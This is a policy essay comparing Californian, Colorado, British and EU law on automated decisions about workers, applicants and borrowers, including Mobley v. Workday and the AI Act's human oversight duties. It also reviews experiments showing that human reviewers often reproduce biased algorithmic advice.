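SB 947 leaves the state's privacy rules in force, so employers covered by those rules, which exclude smaller employers and public bodies, must comply with both. A reviewer who looks only at the scanner log may satisfy SB 947 but not the privacy agency's definition of human involvement, which requires the reviewer to consider any other relevant information too. The dismissal would then still count as automated, and the employer would have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal.

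The employer must give the worker a written notice with the dismissal. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. The worker can then ask for a description of their own data. SB 947 itself contains no right of appeal.

The act's best feature is that it shifts the burden of proof to employers. Once the authorities have shown that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This should help, since the act does not define "primarily" and only the employer knows how its managers reached a decision.

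#### The unions, the employers and the signature

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, summed up the aim as "That bosses should have souls", according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). The unions argue that employers already use software to monitor and discipline people who cannot question it. SmarterArticles cites an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore where the company dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in about a year. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon later replied that supervisors could override the system.

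Employers object to the paperwork. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents them, complained of "10 hoops you have to jump through per tool". Newsom had accepted a similar argument in October 2025, when he vetoed an earlier bill that would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used. The complaint is weaker against SB 947, which drops that requirement and imposes its main duties only when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone based primarily on a machine's output.

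SmarterArticles raises the opposite objection, that approving a machine's result is not the same as making a decision. Amazon's supervisors could already override the system in 2018, so a reviewer who confirms the machine's result from the machine's own data may change very little. The article cites Ben Wagner, who in 2019 used the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which people rubber-stamp software's decisions. It also cites Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure. If the warehouse worker's dismissal turns out to be wrong, the reviewer who approved it could be blamed, although somebody else chose the software and set the limit on idle time.

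The objection is right about the minimum the act requires. Some reviewers will do more than that, and an employer that expects to bear the burden of proof has a reason to let them. But experiments with hiring reviewers suggest that people often go along with a machine's advice, so it would have been safer to require at least one source of evidence from outside the system.

The penalties add little pressure. The civil penalty is US$500 per violation, so an employer that wrongly dismissed 300 people would owe US$150,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, and the state's Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief while investigating. Workers themselves cannot sue under the act.

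### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected applicants in most of the United States have no right to refuse a machine's decision, and depend on discrimination law. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in a federal court in California in 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Mobley alleges that the software screened him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*).

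The claims concern race, sex, age and disability. Some rest on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, software might advance 300 of every 1,000 applicants under 40 but only 180 of every 1,000 aged 40 or over. A single applicant could not see this pattern from a rejection letter, but a group of applicants with access to the data could, and an employer or vendor would then have to justify the difference.

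Workday denies responsibility much as SCHUFA did, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. The court has so far let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge found it plausible that customers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. If that theory succeeds at trial, a company that takes over part of a decision will also take on liability for it.

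In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let other people join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists several rulings from 2026. On 1 June the court held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the applicants cannot see it. On 22 June Lin let the claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state. On 6 July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they cannot, HR Dive reports, so this part of the case could still fail on appeal.

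In its latest move, on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and reject the wider classes the applicants had proposed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argued that those classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. The disputed features came from two different companies, and each customer turns them on and configures them. Workday also argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored the people in the age group.

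Workday has a reasonable point about variety, since one employer may have ignored a score that another relied on. But applicants can hardly prove that software scored them if nobody told them at the time. Colorado's notice would help, because an applicant who asks will learn the software's name and version. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court will hear the motion on the age group on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the group's members would have to sue individually.

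Unlike California's opt-out, discrimination law can give applicants damages and reach the vendor as well as the employer. It does not help the accountant with the misread date unless the software makes that mistake more often for a protected group. It is also slow, as the March hearing will come more than four years after Mobley filed the case.

States have begun to restrict some of the ways companies avoid liability for discrimination involving AI. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls this the strictest provision of its kind in any state, but Colorado's act contains a similar rule from January and goes further on vendors. Colorado courts will divide fault between the developer and the user, and contracts that shift a company's own liability for discrimination to the other party will generally be void.

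### Federal attempts to override state rules

A 2025 federal budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act and its ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said could force AI models to produce false results.

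An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges to block one. PPC Land's report on Colorado's replacement act noted that federal courts were already reviewing what the Constitution allows states to do. The replacement omits the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination that the order had attacked, and may be easier to defend because it mostly requires notices and reviews. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still expected both states' rules to take effect on 1 January.

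## British and EU moves to permit more automation

Britain and the EU started with a ban on solely automated decisions with significant effects, whereas companies in California and Colorado could automate most decisions freely until those states wrote their rules. Britain lifted its ban for most decisions in February 2026. The European Commission proposed a narrower change in November 2025, but the EU has not adopted it.

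### What Britain replaced

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, including Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. They took full effect on 5 February 2026, "with minimal notice", according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. They are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so Article 22's ban still applies to a loan application that software rejected in January 2026.

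A British lender used to be allowed to let software refuse an applicant only if the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. This restriction no longer applies if the lender uses only ordinary financial data. The lender still needs a lawful basis for using the data, but its legitimate interests can be enough. The lender itself must first assess whether those interests outweigh the applicant's. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", in a passage quoted by Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

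Article 22B keeps restrictions on two kinds of decision:

- **Decisions that use sensitive data, even in part.** The controller needs explicit consent, or it must show both a substantial public interest and that a contract or a law makes the decision necessary or permissible.
- **Decisions that rely on a "recognised legitimate interest".** This is a new lawful basis for purposes such as preventing crime, where the controller does not have to weigh its interests against the person's. Software alone may not make a significant decision on this basis.

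If a life insurer's software refuses applicants on the basis of 50 answers, a single answer about their health is enough to trigger the restriction. The insurer can ask for explicit consent, but the consent has to cover all the personal data used in the decision. If the insurer also used a credit record without asking, the consent would not be enough.

### What people get in place of the ban

Under Article 22C, a controller that lets software alone make a significant decision must give the person information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. The EU's Article 22 includes the last three. The added duty to inform is useful because it covers decisions already made about the person, so someone refused a loan should find out that software refused them. However, the article does not specify how soon the lender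 must tell them or in how much detail.

The article also doesn't describe the person who intervenes. The Act's rules for the police are stricter. Police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with "meaningful human involvement". For lenders and employers, the Act requires only "human intervention" and leaves the ICO to explain what a reviewer has to do.

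### Who decides what is meaningful

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A loan officer who always follows a score would therefore have trouble claiming meaningful involvement. Unlike California's regulations, the Act does not list what the officer must know or do.

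Britain's intelligence services face a much looser test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer could have stepped in, even if the officer never opened the file.

Article 22D allows ministers to change the general rules by regulation, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. Ministers can declare that certain kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful. They can also decide which non-legal effects are significant, add safeguards, and specify measures that do not satisfy the existing safeguards.

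British ministers cannot amend Article 22C itself, but they can change how many people it protects by declaring what counts as meaningful human involvement, an issue Uber and its drivers fought over in court. If ministers declared that an employee who reads a one-page summary is meaningfully involved, applicants refused in this way would lose all four safeguards, because the decision would no longer count as solely automated. Ministers could also extend protection, for example by declaring that a reviewer with less than two minutes per case is not meaningfully involved.

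### The regulator's guidance

The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and consulted on it until 29 May. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. As of early December, the March draft seems to be the latest version.

Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the draft requires human involvement to be active, not token. This is close to what European regulators have required since 2017. The ICO evidently thinks organisations need reminding, because its *ADM impact assessment* notes inconsistent practice on this point.

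The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that it found many of those with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. An employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions has no reason to tell rejected candidates about the software or to offer them a human review. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO now expects employers to explain these rights and to check for bias every month.

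### What the Commission proposed

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's rules on data, privacy and AI. Its separate AI part became law in July 2026 and delayed some duties under the AI Act. The data part, still under negotiation, would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording.

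Under the Commission's proposed article, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where it meets one of three conditions, which are still contract, law and explicit consent. This wording replaces the opening "right not to be subject to" automated decisions. It is phrased as a permission, but "only where" still forbids such decisions in all other cases. In that respect it is clearer than the present text, which lawyers read in two different ways for years.

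The substantive change is to the contract exception. A company could rely on it "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under regulators' current guidance, it cannot do so if a less intrusive method would work.

Suppose a regional bank receives 300 loan applications a month and an officer needs half an hour for each. That is 150 hours of work, or about one full-time job. The bank could easily have a person decide, so under the present guidance it probably cannot use the contract exception. It would have to ask applicants for explicit consent and have an officer available for those who decline. Under the Commission's wording, it could let software decide all 300 cases without asking for consent. Refused applicants could still demand human intervention afterwards, because the safeguards paragraph would not change.

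An online lender with 30,000 applications a month would need about 100 officers to assess them by hand, so it already has a decent argument that it cannot offer instant loans without software. The proposal would therefore help smaller lenders most, along with credit agencies, which have had to look for an exception since the SCHUFA judgment.

The Commission kept one limit on the choice of software. Under recital 38 of its proposal, a company with several "equally effective" automated methods should use the least intrusive one. If a model that uses income, debts and payment history predicts defaults as well as one that also uses a year of bank transactions, the lender should choose the model without the transactions. Read literally, though, the recital would let the lender use the more intrusive model if it were right in 94.1 per cent of cases and the simpler one in 94.0, because the two would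 not be equally effective.

| | Present EU rule | Commission's proposal | Britain since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point for ordinary data | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed only on the same three grounds | Allowed, except on the basis of a recognised legitimate interest |
| May a bank automate loan decisions that its staff could make? | Probably only with consent or under a specific law | Yes | Yes |
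| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Unchanged | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest plus a contract or law |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a way to contest | Unchanged | The same three, plus information about the decision |

### The proposal in the Council and Parliament

The EU's data protection authorities gave a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. Their best-known objection, which White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, was to a narrower definition of personal data. Under that definition, a company that scores people under code numbers might be able to argue that it does not hold personal data, and so escape Article 22 altogether, whatever the article's wording.

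EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected to the new Article 22. Its *Assessment of the first draft* warned that companies might find it easier to justify automated decisions wherever there is a contract, and called for the article to be left unchanged. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped recital 38 and the change to Article 22 from its draft compromise text of 20 February 2026. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed this as a sign that policymakers were listening.

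Business groups were less pleased with the governments' caution. Under the headline *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("the Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules"), the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv complained about the GDPR changes in general, saying the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, brings back Recital 38. The recital again describes a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, which EDRi had wanted to keep. But it also appears to bring back the contract change in a less prominent form, by restoring the Commission's clarification that a company may automate a contract decision even if a human could make it.

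*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the governments' ambassadors failed to reach agreement on 7 October but settled on a 179-page text on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The governments kept the existing definition of personal data. White's summary of their position does not mention Article 22, and whether the June wording survived is unconfirmed. This could be checked in recital 38 and the GDPR amendments in Council document 14756/26.

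If the governments kept the recital but left the article unchanged, a court could still hold that the regional bank does not need software to decide 300 applications a month, because a recital is not binding. But the bank would have a good reply, since it had followed the legislators' own explanation of the rule, and a regulator would probably hesitate to fine it.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political camps were still far apart in early October. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the privacy group noyb judged that 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party would weaken privacy. Rudl reports that Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027. It cannot start negotiating with the Council until it has one,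 so the present Article 22 will apply for some time.

### Certainty, cost and people who do not ask

The Commission justified its change on grounds of legal certainty, and the present rule is uncertain. The regional bank probably cannot use the contract exception and the online lender probably can, but nobody knows how many applications a lender must receive before software counts as necessary. A lender that guesses wrong may face a large fine. Lawmakers could remove the uncertainty just as well by requiring a human to check every refusal, so the Commission's argument supports a clearer rule but not necessarily a more permissive one.

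Cost is a better argument for permitting automated decisions. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission said the whole package would save €5 billion by 2029, but that figure also covers cookies and other data rules, so it is weak evidence about automated decisions. In Britain, the technology trade body techUK supported the reform, arguing that most automated decisions carry little risk, and gave personalised services, faster logins and initial credit checks as examples. The first two hardly support its case, because they rarely affect anyone significantly and the old Article 22 therefore mostly did not restrict them.

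The savings come from the decisions that do matter. In an invented example, a lender's software refuses 4,000 applicants a year, 400 of them by mistake. A reviewer needs 15 minutes per case and notices half of the mistakes. The lender could have someone check every refusal before it takes effect, or only the refusals that applicants challenge.

| | Every refusal checked | 200 challenges, spread evenly | 200 challenges, including a fifth of those wrongly refused |
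|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 1,000 hours | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Mistakes among the cases checked | 400 | 20 | 80 |
| Mistakes corrected | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| Mistakes that remain | 200 | 390 | 360 |

If people who challenge a refusal are no more likely than others to have been wrongly refused, each hour of review corrects as many mistakes as before, and the lender saves money only by leaving more mistakes uncorrected. Reviewing on request is more efficient when people with a good case are more likely to come forward. In the last column, where this happens, each hour corrects four times as many mistakes. Even then, 360 people are wrongly refused a loan, compared with 200 if someone checks every case.

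The case for permission therefore depends heavily on whether people know that software made the decision and that they can challenge it. The evidence on this is not encouraging. Very few Robodebt cases reached the tribunal, although appeals were free. The ICO's employers did not know they were making automated decisions. People also differ in how easily they can use such a right. An applicant with a lawyer in the family can write a good challenge in an evening, while someone who struggles with official letters may not realise that a refusal can be challenged.

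A ban also helps people who do not object, because a regulator can enforce it without finding anyone who tried to. The Dutch authority could fine Uber for letting software suspend drivers with no human involved. Under the British articles, software could lawfully suspend a driver if the company told the driver and offered the other safeguards. A British regulator would have to show that those safeguards were missing or did not work, which takes more evidence than showing nobody looked at the case.

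Supporters of permitting automation can fairly reply that the European ban has not prevented much of it either. Lenders that rely on the contract exception already use software to refuse applicants, who have to know their rights just as British applicants do. The ban adds protection where no exception applies, such as when a bank could easily have an officer decide. Whether that protection is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes the officer would catch.

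Britain could reduce the burden on applicants without restoring the ban. The ICO could interpret the information duty in Article 22C as requiring organisations to tell every refused applicant that software made the decision, the main reason for it, and how to reach a person who can change it. Ministers could make this binding under Article 22D. The EU proposal contains no comparable duty to notify people of each decision. But the Commission excluded automated decisions from its plan to let companies omit some of the information they must give people when collecting data, and the governments' June draft kept that exclusion.

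## The EU's human oversight duty and what experiments show

British and EU data protection law both rely on a person to correct software's mistakes, either before a decision takes effect or after someone complains. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires whole classes of software to be designed so that a person can do this. It covers software that helps people make decisions as well as software that makes them alone, so it still applies if a bank has a loan officer approve each refusal.

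The oversight rules apply to high-risk systems. These include software for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. For hiring software, the provider is typically a technology company and the deployer is an employer.

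### What Articles 14, 26 and 86 require

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official consolidated text, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
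- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar

Providers only have to make human oversight possible "as appropriate and proportionate", so a recruiter reading ranked CVs may need different controls from an officer watching a border camera. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and migration authorities.

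Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain *aware* of automation bias, but not that they resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for the problem as asymmetric. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the deployer sets the caseload and decides what happens to an employee who disagrees with the software.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not mention time for oversight, though support could include it, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives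 before introducing such a system at work. Deployers of systems for the listed uses must tell people when the software makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

Under *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies when a deployer decides "on the basis of" the system's output, so it can cover decisions in which a human took a real part, which the GDPR's right to an explanation does not cover on the Amsterdam court's reading. AlgoSoc nevertheless expects Article 86 to have a limited practical impact, because it applies only to high-risk systems and only where EU law does not already provide the same right.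 The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively.

None of the three articles gives the affected person a right to refuse. An overseer may reverse the system's output, but a rejected applicant cannot use Article 14 to demand that anyone review the case.

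#### The postponed dates

The oversight duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, along with most other rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. It also weakened a general training duty, so companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, but only have to take measures to support that understanding.

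Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, postpones only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in another chapter. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. It is unclear whether a court would accept that.

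### How recruiters and bankers used AI advice

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

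The applicants in the experiment were 528 members of the public, who did two tasks in February 2023. To represent work, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To represent borrowing, each received a loan of 100 experimental units (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and then chose how much to send back to the lender.

The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. For each task, a "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. They were also more accurate, at about 91 to 92 per cent against 84.5 per cent for the fair models, but the researchers did not test either kind on separate data.

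Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals largely ignored the advice. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias.

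Yet the advice changed the outcome. Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the discrimination against men disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, despite the warning.

Advice that people mostly ignored could still reverse the direction of discrimination, because even a weak influence matters if it always works in the same direction. If 100 managers would otherwise split evenly between a man and a woman, and the model persuades five of them to switch to the man, he wins by 55 to 45. The effect would be hard to notice in a single manager's choices, but over thousands of applications women would lose many jobs.

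In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said their role was to represent their employer's perspective, and that they would put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A deployer can provide both, but a provider can hardly build them into the software.

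The experiment is a limited test of Article 14. The professionals chose between two applicants, whereas many real overseers receive a proposed decision and have to find what is wrong with it. Adding numbers for five minutes also represents a real job poorly.

### Biased advice on equally good CVs

People followed the machine much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 US residents online to screen CVs for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, and obtained usable data from 528. Most participants had little or no experience as recruiters or managers.

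For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates. Four of the candidates were qualified men with equally good work histories, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. A participant who passed the check therefore had to choose either two white candidates and one other, or one white candidate and two others. The researchers signalled race through names and through membership of student and cultural associations.

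Participants first chose without AI. In three further rounds they saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias was based on how real language models had ranked such CVs. Some participants saw advice that matched common racial stereotypes, and others saw the opposite. These were the results for well-paid jobs:

| AI advice | AI recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
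|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the machine's recommendations almost exactly. They resisted severe bias a little, but about nine in ten still went along with it. Even people who called the recommendations poor were influenced by them. When the recommendations were severely biased against white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white candidates than without AI. Hiring experience made no significant difference in an exploratory analysis.

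The researchers excluded the 345 of 2,300 rounds (15 per cent) in which a participant picked the unqualified candidate. The results therefore describe people who were paying at least some attention, while hiring decisions at a real employer also include those made by inattentive recruiters.

The participants could not tell that a particular recommendation was wrong, because the candidates were equally good. Choosing the two white candidates for one job is defensible. The discrimination appears only when someone compares many choices, so an overseer who sees one shortlist at a time could meet every requirement of Article 14 and still miss it.

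That also helps to explain the difference from the JRC study. For people with four minutes to choose between equally qualified candidates, the machine's advice was a convenient way to break the tie. The JRC's professionals compared applicants who differed in age, education and income, had just written down their own preferences, and often had a reason to choose differently from the model. They mostly did not follow the advice, while the other group followed it closely, but neither group removed the bias in it.

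### Earlier and more recent evidence

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. Skitka and colleagues (1999) had students operate a simulated cockpit with an automated aid that was usually right. The students missed problems that the aid failed to report, and sometimes obeyed a wrong prompt even though their instruments contradicted it. People who worked without the aid did better on those events.

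Later experiments tested decisions about people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study by Green and Chen (2019) in which participants assessed pretrial case files with and without an algorithmic risk score. The score improved participants' predictions, but they remained less accurate than the algorithm alone. Participants were supposed to correct the algorithm, but they added a bias of their own by raising their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones in response to the score.

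Civil servants have sometimes done better. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received advice about teachers' contracts from either an algorithm or a human expert, and were no more likely to follow the algorithm. In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggested that it had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade.

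*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a May 2026 experiment in which researchers passed 122 test questions to people because the AI had low confidence in its answers. The AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. One form of help, based on the AI's two leading answers, raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The help was therefore least useful in the cases where human oversight matters most. Another form, which helped with parts of the task, produced no significant gain even where the AI was right.

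These studies show that people often fail as a check on software, but the findings are a poor guide to how often a particular bank's staff will fail. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most work on oversight is either conceptual or relies on controlled studies of artificial tasks. Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that there are still few studies comparing the fairness of hiring by humans, by AI and by the two together. Evidence from real cases is rare, but one example is the Michigan unemployment agency, which later reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings in which its staff had taken some part.

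### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers can make results worse even if they correct some mistakes. Suppose a machine decides 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer corrects three of those errors but also overturns four right answers. That leaves 10 − 3 + 4 = 11 errors, one more than without the review.

The reviewer could improve on the machine by finding more errors, by overturning fewer right answers, or both.

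| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Errors left in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The original reviewer | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Finds more errors | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Overturns fewer right answers | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Does both | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The general condition is that corrections must outnumber wrongful overrides. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right answers the reviewer overturns, review helps only when

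*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

With *e* at 10 per cent, there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The original reviewer overturns 30 per cent of the wrong answers and 4.4 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of just under seven.

This condition becomes harder to meet as software improves. If the machine makes only 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the same reviewer would correct six of them and overturn about 44 right answers, leaving 58 errors, nearly three times as many as without review. Such a reviewer should intervene less often, or only in selected cases.

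The same reviewer can be more useful when given only selected cases. Suppose the machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases but can flag 200 cases as uncertain, and these contain 80 of the errors. Reviewing only those 200, the reviewer would correct 24 errors and overturn about five right answers, leaving 81 errors. The reviewer would also have five times as long for each case. But the cases flagged as uncertain may be hard for people too, and nobody would review the errors the machine made with high confidence. If the machine were biased with high confidence, as in the Washington study, this selection could hide the bias from the reviewer.

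Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. Suppose the seven changes in the first example all turned refusals into loans. Three applicants would rightly get a loan, and four would get one they could not repay. At the €400 profit per repaid loan and €6,000 loss per default used earlier for a lender's cut-off, the reviewer's changes would cost the lender a net €22,800. The three applicants might still think the review worthwhile. An employer or lender that looks only at its own costs has a reason to discourage overrides, even when the law gives staff the authority to make them.

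### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green, who co-wrote the study of pretrial risk scores, took the argument further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they called for oversight that the evidence suggests people generally cannot provide. The policies could therefore cause harm themselves, because governments might adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm on the assurance that a person would catch its mistakes. When that person missed them, the agency and the software's vendor could shift the blame to him or her.

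The same could happen under the AI Act. A vendor might sell a CV-screening program with clear explanations and an override button, and an employer might assign a trained recruiter with full authority to use both. If the program had the moderate bias tested in the Washington study, the recruiter would probably reproduce it without noticing. The recruiter would have approved every shortlist, and both companies could point to their oversight arrangements.

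Green wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one was appropriate at all and that evidence supported the planned form of oversight. The public and its elected representatives would then review that justification and decide whether to approve the system. He did not propose letting algorithms run without human reviewers.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not rely on overseers alone. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness among these requirements. A provider therefore cannot lawfully use human oversight to justify selling a badly built system. This is a good answer to the charge that oversight excuses faulty software, provided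 regulators enforce the other requirements just as seriously.

Oversight also works in some settings. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare experts in Britain who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, and drivers who intervened when an autonomous car was heading into danger. A case study by the German research institute HIIG found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous lending cases. People seem most likely to help when they have information the software lacks, such as why an applicant's income fell last year. Green's criticism is most convincing where reviewers have only the software's data and a few minutes to check it.

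Another reply is that reducing errors is only one purpose of oversight. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the AI Act, also links oversight to accountability and empathy. A human reviewer might listen to a rejected applicant and take responsibility for the answer, even if the answer stayed the same. But this argument gives little reason to involve an employee who approves 240 flags a day and never speaks to anyone affected.

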